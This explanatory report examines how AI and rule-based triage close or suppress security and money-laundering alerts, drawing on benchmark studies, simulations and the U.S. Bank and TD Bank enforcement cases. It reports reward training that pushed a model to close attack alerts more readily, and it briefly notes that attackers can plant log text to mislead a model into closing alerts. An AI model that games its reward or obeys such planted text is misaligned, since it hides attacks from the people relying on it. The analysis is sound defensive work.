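Learning theorists call this kind of feedback "apple tasting". A learner receives apples one at a time and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For an alert system, tasting means flagging a case, a good apple is a real case and a rotten one is a false alarm. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) credits Helmbold and colleagues with the first study of the problem, in 2000.

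Suppose exactly one kind of case is real and the learner doesn't know which. If it were told the truth after every case, it could dismiss everything until its first miss and then never make another mistake. With apple-tasting feedback, the learner finds out the truth only about cases it raises, so the same strategy never learns anything. If 10,000 cases of the real kind arrived in a row, it would miss all 10,000.

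The remedy is to flag some apparently harmless cases at random. If the learner flags each with probability *p*, it raises at most 10,000 × *p* false alarms on average. It also misses the kind that is actually harmful about 1/*p* times before it flags one and learns what it is. The total number of errors is smallest when *p* is 1%, which gives about 100 false alarms and 100 misses.

Helmbold and colleagues proved a general version. They showed how to convert a learner that makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses with full feedback into one that makes, on average, at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes in T cases with apple-tasting feedback. In the example, M₊ is 0, M₋ is 1 and T is 10,000, so the limit is 200 mistakes. Over a million cases it would be 2,000, so the limit per case falls as the learner sees more cases. Raman and colleagues showed that learning is still possible when some labels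 are noisy, and that the number of extra mistakes again grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

The difficulty arises because real cases are rare. If all but one kind of case were real, the learner could flag everything and make only one mistake before identifying the exception. An alert system instead receives few real cases, and organisations buy it to dismiss nearly everything.

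The security company Expel already sends analysts a random subset of the alerts that its model classifies as benign, according to its *How we built this*. The theory also gives a rough idea of how the best share to send depends on how bad a miss is. The 1% in the example applies when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the best share would be 10%.

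## Security alerts closed by AI or blocked by exclusions

A team that receives 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day, as the supercomputing centre's does, needs software to close or prevent most of them. Even perfect triage would miss some attacks, because they set off no useful alert. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks on the centre between 2018 and 2022.

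### Where alerts disappear

The AI that closes alerts is usually one filter among several. The security company Sophos monitors the networks of many organisations. Its paper *A needle in a stack of needles* follows two weeks of data from the first log entries to the analysts' queue.

| Stage | What remains |
|---|---:|
| Events in the logs | 11.8 trillion |
| Alerts from detection rules and models | 2.6 billion |
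| After grouping related alerts | 251.4 million |
| After suppression rules | 211 million |
| High and critical severity only | 138,917 |
| After an AI closes the unlikely threats | 81,573 |

The AI closed 57,344 alerts, 41% of those it scored, but fixed rules removed far more. Suppression rules, which cover activity such as a customer's own vulnerability scans, removed about 40 million, and the severity cut-off set aside almost all of the remaining 211 million. Analysts look at lower-severity alerts mainly for context, after a more serious alert on the same machine. They used such alerts to confirm that password-stealing malware had infected one customer's computer. An attack that triggered only lower-severity alerts would probably go unnoticed, however accurate the AI was.

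### Why AI agents closed real attacks

Language-model agents can look up the evidence about an alert themselves. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test how well agents do this, using four days of replayed logs from a staged attack on a test network. An agent starts with one alert, searches the surrounding logs, and then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst. The researchers ran five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates.

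| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own decision | 115 (51%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (52%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) | 3 |
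| Chain-of-Verification | Asks itself checking questions, then revises | 158 (70%) | 69 |

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most.

One cause was that the agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Across the five designs, 1,148 dismissals came after investigations that found no records, and 937 of them (82%) were correct. Since 82% of all alerts were harmless, finding no records was hardly evidence that an alert was harmless. The other 211 dismissals were missed attacks. There were 602 misses in total, so about two-thirds of them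 happened even though the agent had found some records.

Self-review also introduced more errors than it corrected. With Self-Refine, the agent reversed 95 of its decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. With Chain-of-Verification, it reversed 157, correcting 25 and introducing 132. Under Self-Refine, the agent mostly turned correct dismissals into false alarms. Under Chain-of-Verification, it mostly dismissed attacks it had first caught, and the number caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine reversals, the agent had found no new records since its first decision and only reinterpreted the old ones.

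The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five found fewer records before a dismissal. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Dismissal ought to require stronger evidence, because people may never check a dismissed alert, but none of the five designs required it.

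The five agent designs often missed different attacks, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five. An organisation that ran all five agents and escalated every alert that any of them flagged, following the "believe the positive" rule, would catch 199 attack alerts and send analysts 143 harmless ones. It would miss at most half as many attack alerts as the best single agent, but each alert would require five investigations.

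### A stricter test for dismissal

Tsegai's team used these findings to design a system called AIDA, which divides each investigation among three language-model agents. The first searches the logs and gives a verdict with its evidence. The second sees the verdict and evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The third makes the decision or asks for another round of searching, with a maximum of three rounds.

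The third agent needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert, so a search that finds nothing isn't enough on its own.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones to analysts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, while the other designs escalated between 8.5% and 14.0%. Since 18.0% of the alerts came from the attack, nearly all the extra work was on real cases. AIDA also made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

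AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, the supercomputing centre would get about 280 false alarms on a day with 24,000 alerts. Each team member would have about 31 false alarms to check, instead of 2,700 alerts. Running AIDA on all 24,000 alerts would cost roughly $2,600 a day, at about 11 cents an alert. Nobody has tested whether the harmless alerts at such a centre are as easy to clear as those in ALERT-BENCH.

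The division into three agents probably didn't cause the fall in misses. The third agent overruled the first on 31 alerts, all harmless ones that the first had marked for escalation, so it reduced false alarms but caught no additional attacks. It also never requested a second round. When Tsegai and colleagues ran the first agent alone on 300 of the alerts, it caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the first agent gathers evidence, including its instruction to treat an empty search as inconclusive. An organisation that could accept a few more false alarms might get much of the benefit from that agent alone, which processed less than a fifth as much text as the full system.

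ALERT-BENCH is also a narrow test. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known in advance which rules to pick, but an agent could do well on this test by recognising the type of alert without investigating much. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. Turcotte and colleagues found something similar with alerts from the same family of staged attacks. A baseline that used only how often each type of alert had proved malicious missed 12.4% of attack alerts, not much more than the 9.0% their trained model missed.

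All but five of the attack alerts came from website probing. AIDA missed four of those five, including one of the two in which the intruder gained extra privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few for a reliable miss rate, but missing an intruder who gains privileges would matter much more than missing one of a hundred similar probes.

A second staged attack was a better test of whether AIDA works on alerts unlike those used to develop it. The attack included password cracking and data theft, and produced only 20 of the 337 alerts (6%). AIDA caught 19 of those 20 and wrongly escalated two harmless alerts. With so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%.

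The choice of language model also affects the results. With the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, AIDA did as well as with GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert subset, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught only 9% of attack alerts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the high miss rates of the five simpler designs may not hold for newer models.

Tests on companies' own alerts would be more convincing, but they don't always report misses. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used several thousand investigations from working security operations centres to develop and test a team of agents. For alerts that needed action, the team's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The results don't include recall, and with an F1 of 0.78 the team could have missed between 0% and 36% of those alerts.

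### Recall within an alert budget

A detector can catch more attacks by raising more alerts, so its recall means little unless analysts have time to read them all. An alert budget is the number of false alarms a team can handle in a day. To measure recall within the budget, a researcher sorts the alerts by score, works down the list until the false alarms use up the budget, and calculates the share of attacks found by then.

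In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 staff and about 415,000 log events a day, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems, and staged 26 types of attack in it. He set a limit of ten false alarms a day. The table compares four ways of detecting the attacks.

| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found, no budget | Attacks found within budget |
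|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching known bad patterns | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Rules adjusted to the company | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combining weak signals, with less weight on common ones | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Adjusted rules and weak signals combined across linked accounts and devices | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Pattern matching finds no attacks under the limit on false alarms, although it looks like the best method when there is no limit. The attacks are scattered among thousands of false alarms with similar scores, so even a limit of 100 false alarms a day would let it find only 1% of attacks.

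These figures somewhat overstate real performance, because the calculation uses the correct answers to decide where in the list to stop. A real team has to set its threshold in advance. When Canale set thresholds in advance using separate simulations, the methods that combined signals found about as many attacks as before, but they exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven test simulations.

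Testing with a budget can also show that a ranking is worse than chance. *CT0* (2026) tested an AI model on 1.59 million alerts from the same family of staged attacks as ALERT-BENCH, sorted into about 47,000 groups. When only a quarter of the groups could be kept, the model kept 6.0% of those containing attacks, while ranking by alert counts alone kept 42.4%. A random choice would have kept about 25%, so the model tended to rank attacks below harmless alerts. It was given only alert signatures and rough counts, whereas the agents in ALERT-BENCH could search the surrounding logs.

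A team that cares more about misses than workload can set a false-negative rate and then report how much a filter shortens the queue at that rate, as *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* recommends.

### What happens when a language model filters the queue

Canale next put a language model between the detectors and the analysts. The model read each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close alerts it classified as harmless. In this experiment, the detectors had found 39 attacks. An attack could set off several alerts, so Canale counted it as erased only if the model closed all of them.

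| Filter | False alarms a day | Attacks erased, of 39 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, allowed to close only low-risk alerts with high confidence | 7.3 | 11 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, which would look like a great success to anyone who measured only the size of the alert queue. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 removed about 44 false alarms but hid 12 attacks from analysts. That is about one attack for every four false alarms, a ratio few organisations would accept. In a real company, where attacks are much rarer, the model would remove many more false alarms for each attack it hid, but it might still hide a third of the attacks.

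Training can make a model close alerts too readily. Canale trained a small model on correct answers and then with rewards. The model earned one point for closing a harmless alert and lost one for closing an attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned half a point if the alert was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing the alert earns 1 − 2*p* points on average and sending it on earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 40%.

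Under the break-even rule, an organisation that would lose $5,000 from a miss and pays $10 for a review should close an alert only if the chance of an attack is below about 0.2%. Before the reward training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen in training. Afterwards, that share rose in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but couldn't test this directly, and each run learned from only a small number of alerts.

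Attackers can also write text that ends up in the logs and misleads the model into closing an alert.

### A fixed policy that decides first

Canale's recommended system limits what the model may close. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts. The detectors give every other alert a risk score from 0 to 1, and a fixed policy sends those scoring 0.9 or above to analysts. The model reviews the rest and may close an alert only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9.

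Canale tried this with Gemini 4 in three simulations, then in three more generated after he had settled the design. He wrote ten of the 26 attack types after adjusting the detection rules. The table also shows the initial results separately for these held-out attacks and the others.

| Attacks | Reached analysts | Erased by the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial simulations | 61% (127 of 209) | 0 |
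| – types known when he adjusted the rules | 88% (113 of 128) | 0 |
| – held-out types | 17% (14 of 81) | 0 |
| Fresh simulations | 57% | 4 |

In the initial simulations, the model cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without keeping any detected attacks from analysts. Only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on its decisions, because the other 102 would have reached analysts regardless. In the new simulations, the model kept four attacks from analysts, so the perfect initial result was partly luck.

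The fixed policy only partly explains why attacks still reached analysts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. The detectors produced these additional alerts by extending suspicion to linked accounts and devices. In one simulation, 67% of attacks still reached analysts when the model reviewed alerts from these detectors, compared with 37% when the same model reviewed alerts from a simpler set. By comparison, removing the limits on what the model could close would have lost four more attacks in the initial simulations and prevented 2.5 false alarms a day.

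The confidence limit works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. A small model that Canale trained reported 0.9 with every answer, because all its training examples did. The limit therefore never stopped it from closing an alert, and one version of the model erased 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. A policy based on the detectors' risk score doesn't have this problem.

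The figure for held-out attacks is low mainly because the detectors raised no usable alert for 67 of the 81 attacks, so the model had no alert to close in those cases. An organisation that tested only its AI would have reported no erased attacks in the initial simulations, even though 82 of the 209 attacks never reached an analyst.

Attacks are easier to find in the simulated company than in a real one because it logs everything and is attacked about 49 times a day. When Canale ran his detectors on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with a limit of 100 false alarms a day, they found the intruders' activity only once. Those records came from a single source, so the detectors had little to combine.

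### A working system that samples its own closures

Evidence from systems in daily use is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* covers 87 core studies, only a few of which include evidence from production or the field. One exception is the study by Turcotte and colleagues of AACT, a system that closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts at Sophos in six months, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

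The agents in ALERT-BENCH investigate alerts, whereas AACT predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation, mainly from how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. If the predicted chance is low enough, AACT closes the alert before anyone sees it.

The team can estimate AACT's misses because it sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. It samples by alert type so that a few common types don't dominate. The sample also provides new labels for retraining, while the team removes AACT's own closures from the training data (about 729,000 alerts in one set of 1.2 million). This avoids the decline in performance that can occur when each new model learns from the previous one's dismissals.

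Analysts had investigated about 13% of the alerts in that set. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved investigation, a miss rate of 1.36% would mean about 5,700 wrongly closed alerts in six months. The misses came to less than one a week per customer. In all but two known cases, the event behind a missed alert had also set off other alerts. Sophos gives this as its reason for tolerating a few missed alerts, since the goal is for analysts to find the incident. But if those two cases came from the sample, there were probably more like them among the alerts that nobody checked.

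AACT's 1.36% and AIDA's 3.1% measure different things, so the lower rate doesn't show that AACT is better. Tsegai's team knew which alerts came from the staged attack, whereas AACT's rate leaves out any attack that analysts also overlook. AACT's low rate shows that it imitates the analysts well, which is valuable if they are good and rested.

A system that relies on past decisions may also handle new types of alert poorly. When a type of alert has no history at a customer, Turcotte and colleagues set its local investigation rate to zero, the same as for a type that analysts there have always ignored. Other inputs, such as how long ago the type last appeared and how analysts at other customers have treated it, can help AACT distinguish new types from ignored ones. The researchers suggest starting from an assumed rate instead of zero. A simpler safeguard would be to send the first few alerts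 of any new type to a person.

### Exclusions that nobody revisits

AACT's developers can send some of its closures to an analyst, but an exclusion leaves nothing to send.

Dhananjeyan and U measured how exclusions build up in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules used in many commercial and open security products, by examining 8,234 changes to the rules over nine years. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up alerting in fewer circumstances than at the start, and 37 in more. The average number of exclusions per rule also rose, so the increase isn't due only to the collection's growth.

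The researchers estimate that 89.9% of exclusions are still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. About half of the withdrawals happened within six months and three-quarters within a year, and withdrawals after that were very rare.

Their explanation is that people review a rule when it raises a useless alert. An exclusion stops those alerts, so it also removes the usual reason to review the rule again. Whoever is dealing with the noise that day adds the exclusion, but nobody is responsible for removing it later. Removing it is also harder, because someone has to find out why it was added and whether that reason still applies.

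One rule alerts when a program loads a Windows component that handles backup copies of files. Backup software does this routinely, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a computer. Maintainers have added 27 exclusions to the rule over the years. 24 are still there, and the other three were replaced by rewritten versions of the same exclusions. One of the 24 exempts every program in the Windows "Program Files" folder. According to a comment beside it, users should replace the folder with the specific programs they know to be safe. The exclusion has not changed in the public version for three and a half years, so any organisation that copies the rule without reading the comment exempts the whole folder.

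An exclusion can remain appropriate for years. Windows Defender still re-creates its scheduled tasks, for example, so the exclusion for its upgrades may be as sensible now as it was in 2022. The public record can't show which exclusions are wrong, because that depends on what runs on each organisation's computers. It also can't show how many organisations remove or narrow an exclusion in their own copies.

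The count is approximate. The researchers used a program to detect added exclusions. One of them checked a sample by hand and agreed with the program's results 83% of the time, which would put the true number of additions nearer 1,360. The program also misses some additions and counts some rewordings as withdrawals, so the real imbalance may be larger than 5.4 to 1.

How long exclusions persist seems unrelated to the risk they create, which is more worrying than the persistence itself. Some rules are the only ones in the collection that detect a particular attack technique, so an exclusion on one of them may leave no other way to notice it. If maintainers considered this, they would withdraw those exclusions sooner, but 63 of 71 exclusions on such rules were still in force (89%), compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on rules that partly overlap with others (86%), a difference well within chance.

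### Expiry dates and review by consequence

Dhananjeyan and U suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that somebody has to decide to keep it. When an exclusion expires automatically, the old false alarms return, perhaps thousands in a day, and a tired analyst may restore the exclusion without checking anything. A review date only triggers a reminder, and if everyone ignores it, the exclusion stays in force.

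Nearly 1,400 of the exclusions that the researchers followed are still in force, so reviewing each one annually would mean about 27 reviews a week. Most of the exclusions would probably be harmless, and reviewers who approve one harmless exclusion after another are likely to become as inattentive as analysts who close one harmless alert after another.

Reviewing exclusions is manageable if maintainers start with the riskiest ones. The researchers propose judging each exclusion by how much it covers and whether an attacker without special privileges could meet its condition. They applied both tests to 5,336 file names and folders that appear in exclusions. About 12% were broad and easy for an attacker to use, so maintainers should review these first. Another 18% were narrow and required privileges that an ordinary intruder lacks, so maintainers can leave them alone. Most of the rest name a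 single file, which gives an attacker less to exploit.

The 63 exclusions on rules with no overlap are another obvious place to start, and one person could check them in a few days. A maintainer could also run these checks when somebody proposes an exclusion and is still there to explain why they want it. One maintainer did something like this unprompted, replacing five exclusions that named only a program with three that gave its full location.

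An organisation should repeat the review for its own systems, because it knows which software it runs and which machines matter most, and it may have other tools that watch for the same attack. A rule update is also a good time to check inherited exclusions, since few will come up for review again.

AI triage could make some exclusions unnecessary. Maintainers add exclusions because people can't keep closing the same harmless alert, but an agent can. If an exclusion blocks 1,000 alerts a day, investigating them with a system like AIDA would cost about $110 a day. That is too much for most exclusions, but it may be worthwhile for a broad one on an important rule. The agent would still make mistakes, but it would leave a record of each alert it closed that somebody could check.

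## Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks screen payments for fraud, such as purchases with stolen card details, and for money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. Similar software can do both jobs, but a bank usually finds out when it has wrongly approved a fraudulent card payment, while it may never find out that it missed laundering.

### Disputes, blocked payments and suspicions

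When a bank approves a fraudulent card payment, the cardholder often sees it on a statement and disputes it. A blocked payment can't be disputed, so the bank doesn't know whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer unless the customer gets in touch, and many customers just pay another way.

Suppose the 10,000 cases in the worked example are card payments, and the bank blocks the 500 that the AI flags. Customers later dispute the 20 frauds among the payments it approved. The bank knows about every miss, but not that 420 of the payments it blocked were legitimate. If it counts every block as a fraud prevented, it will calculate precision as 100% instead of 16%, and recall as 96% (500/520) instead of 80%. This is the selective labels problem in reverse, because the hidden errors are false alarms. To find them, the bank could ask customers to confirm blocked payments, or let a small random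 share of flagged payments through and accept some losses.

Customers also take time to dispute charges. If they have reported only 10 of the 20 frauds the AI missed when the bank evaluates it, recall will look like 89% (80/90), even if the bank has correctly counted the 80 it caught. A model retrained that day would be trained to treat the other 10 as legitimate. Waiting longer gives better labels but delays training on new kinds of fraud. Some cardholders never notice a small charge, so a few missed frauds are never reported.

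In money laundering, the customer who makes the payment is often involved in the crime, and the bank loses nothing. The best label available is usually the bank's own decision to send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR). American banks send these to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The legal test in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) is whether the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that transactions totalling at least $5,000 are suspicious. A SAR therefore records a suspicion, and banks seldom learn whether it was right.

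German figures suggest that fewer than one report in 100 leads to a prosecution. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, cites them in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. Germany's financial intelligence unit reported in 2022 that it had forwarded 15.3% of 337,186 reports to law enforcement, and that prosecutors had closed 95% of the resulting cases without a prosecution. Many of the customers who weren't prosecuted may still have been laundering money, since a prosecutor needs much stronger evidence than a bank needs to report a customer.

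### What each step leaves in the records

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on TD Bank describes the usual process. Software checks transactions against rules, called scenarios, and raises an alert when a transaction or series of transactions matches one. An analyst reads the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation or a suspicious activity report (SAR). Banks may also score customers, limit the number of alerts, or have an AI close some alerts before an analyst sees them.

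| What happens | Does a person review it? | Outcome in the records |
|---|---|---|
| The software never monitors this type of payment | No | None |
| The activity falls below the alert threshold | No | None |
| A cap or similar rule holds the alert back | No | None |
| An AI closes the alert | No | None, or "not suspicious" |
| An analyst closes the alert | Yes | "Not suspicious" |
| The bank files a SAR | Yes | "Suspicious" |

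Only the last two rows contain a human judgement, and neither contains proof. A bank that trains an AI on these records is mostly teaching it to imitate the bank's analysts on the kinds of activity that the bank's rules already catch.

### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

In February 2018, the parent company of U.S. Bank agreed to pay $528 million over criminal charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The bank had capped its money-laundering alerts at the number its staff could handle. Managers did this with fixed rules and a simple scoring tool rather than AI, but the effect was the same as when an AI dismisses alerts. The case also left an unusually full record of how the misses stayed hidden.

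The bank accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* about its conduct as true. Part of the bank's monitoring software scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer, and the bank investigated only the highest-scoring cases, up to a monthly limit. That limit fell from 1,500 cases in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew. The other part ran 22 rules called Queries, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six rules that raised the most. As early as 2005, an internal document described the limits as a "risk item" because they increasingly depended on staffing. In 2012, the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators.

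According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the bank also had a rule that once an account had triggered a Query, no Query could raise another alert on it for 90 days, even if the first alert had led the bank to report the customer in a SAR.

From at least 2007, staff checked the caps with below-threshold tests. They took a sample of cases just outside the alert limits, investigated them as if they had raised alerts, and counted how many warranted a SAR. A consultant did something similar for the bank in 2014, after senior managers learned of the caps.

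| Test | Cases sampled | Share that looked suspicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bank's tests, as of October 2009 | 47 | 36% (17 SARs) |
| Bank's tests, year to November 2011 | not stated | 30–80%, depending on the Query |
| Consultant's test of Queries | 68 | 38% (26 accounts) |
| Consultant's test of the scoring tool | 97 | 22% (21 accounts) |

The memo reporting the 2009 result gives the share as 26%, but its own count of 17 in 47 is 36%. For 2011, FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an average of 50%, which is consistent with the Justice Department's range across four Queries. The consultant used a looser standard than the bank, counting any account whose activity had no reasonable explanation.

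These rates are far too high for a sensible threshold. The law allowed a fine of up to $25,000 for each SAR that a bank wilfully failed to file, or more for larger transactions. If a case had a 50% chance of deserving a SAR, skipping its review exposed the bank to an average fine of up to $12,500 if the failure came to light. An investigation would normally cost much less.

These rates apply only to cases near the limits, though, and the other dismissed alerts were probably less suspicious. When the bank later re-examined several periods, most of them six months long, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 SARs, a rate of about 9%. The re-examination also covered other failings, such as unmonitored Western Union transfers. The government's documents give different counts of the late SARs that resulted from suppressed alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice complaint attributes 987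 to the caps and to gaps in the Queries' coverage, while FinCEN attributes 1,528 to alert suppression.

The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the scoring tool's limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of 500. That is about 3% of the 16,500 extra alerts it would have read. The bank said it cut the limit because investigators would find more by working on Queries. The low percentage gives that reason some merit, but the bank also capped the largest Queries.

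Staff wanted to lower the thresholds after seeing the test results, but the bank didn't have enough investigators. In April 2012, it stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers below the threshold would eventually cross it and get a review anyway. The employee who came up with this reason had a small sample in which fewer than half did so, and he hadn't considered the delay. According to the agreed facts, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it wasn't dealing with. The person who wrote the minutes left this out partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, could ask to see them.

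A new head of anti-money-laundering ordered an end to the scoring tool's fixed quota. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with a minimum score chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly number stayed between 380 and 610. A threshold that looks like a judgement about risk can therefore be a limit on staffing, and an outsider who saw only an AI's threshold couldn't tell which it was. The Queries stayed capped until 2014. In June 2013, over 57,000 customers triggered alerts about wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

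Customers had no reason to complain about suppressed alerts, so the tests were the bank's main evidence of what it missed. The people who could end the tests would otherwise have had to find money for more investigators. FinCEN later fined a former U.S. Bank executive $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. A bank that lets an AI close alerts has the same conflict of interest if the managers who benefit from a shorter queue also control the checks on what the AI closed.

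### Payments that TD Bank never monitored

Below-threshold tests cover only activity that the software examines. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 after leaving most of its transactions out of its monitoring software. This too was a failure of management, not of AI. From about 2011, the software did not check most cheques, transfers between the bank's own accounts, and domestic automated clearing house payments, which include wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92% of transactions unchecked, amounting to 74% of total value, or about $18.3 trillion.

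Most of that money was surely legitimate. FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion, less than 0.01% of the unmonitored value, though the two figures cover different periods and the $1.5 billion includes only the transactions that were discovered. With such a low base rate, a bank can't have people review every payment, but it can sample each type before deciding to ignore it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, TD Bank did not systematically review these decisions after 2008.

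Some payments went unnoticed even after the bank began to monitor them. In August 2020, it added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two rules designed for wire transfers. The rules raised an alert when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank didn't let personal customers move more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever raise an alert about Zelle payments alone.

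In about 2011, TD Bank also turned off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on. It forgot them, much like the exclusions in security software, and they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, two laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in cash.

Senior staff at TD Bank knew about the U.S. Bank case. One of them told an oversight committee that TD Bank, unlike U.S. Bank, tested below the threshold of each rule. By then TD Bank had effectively stopped this testing, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of about 40 rules.

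Outsiders exposed some of the misses. From 2018 to 2023, the bank handled more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a fraudulent investment scheme. Nearly half of the transactions, worth over $40 million, were cheques, which the bank wasn't monitoring properly. According to the FinCEN order, the bank filed its first SARs on the scheme only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and these covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. It didn't report most of the rest until 2024.

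### Machine learning and language models in the queue

Published results for AI triage usually give how much work it saves or the share of alerts that prove useful. Nobody independent of the banks and vendors seems to have published a figure for how many suspicious cases a working bank misses when an AI closes its alerts.

In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at OCBC, a Singapore bank, describe the bank's live system for finding money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on the proceeds of fraud. They report that a machine-learning model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. The model replaced fixed rules as the source of alerts.

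| | Fixed rules | Machine learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share of reviewed alerts confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules a month (calculated) | about 129 | about 269 |

With the model, analysts confirm about twice as many mules for 43% more alerts, which seems to be a large improvement. The 89% measures only precision, so it would be the same whether the model had dismissed ten mules or a thousand.

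Such a high share may even mean that the threshold is too strict. OCBC raises an alert when a customer scores at least 0.8, and the researchers adjust the scores where necessary so that 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being a mule. If the scores are accurate, a customer who scores 0.79 is very probably a mule, but no analyst will review that customer unless another of the bank's checks flags them. The scores could be too high, because the training data contained one mule for every five other customers, a far higher proportion than in the real population. A below-threshold test would show whether the scores are too high, and analysts would need about half a week to review a sample of 50 customers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8.

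Mules are easier to label than other launderers because the fraud has a victim, who may go to the police. OCBC's labels come from police orders to seize money and from its analysts' decisions. To reach the ratio of one to five, the researchers had to add roughly 7,900 customers whom nobody had investigated and count them as innocent. If 0.3% of those were mules, about 24 labels would be wrong. That would do little harm to training, but a test set built the same way couldn't reveal kinds of mule that neither the police nor the analysts had noticed.

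Older results show the tradeoff more directly. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) cites a 2020 test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes a more cautious two-stage method that reduced alerts by 5.4% with no reported loss of detection. Such a loss can only be measured on cases that somebody had already found suspicious.

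Language models have mostly been tested on artificial data. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that reads an alert along with the customer's history and the bank's policies, then recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating. The system must cite evidence for each claim and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts its conclusion. It then changes a key fact, for example by removing a link to a risky counterparty, and checks whether the recommendation and its reasons change accordingly.

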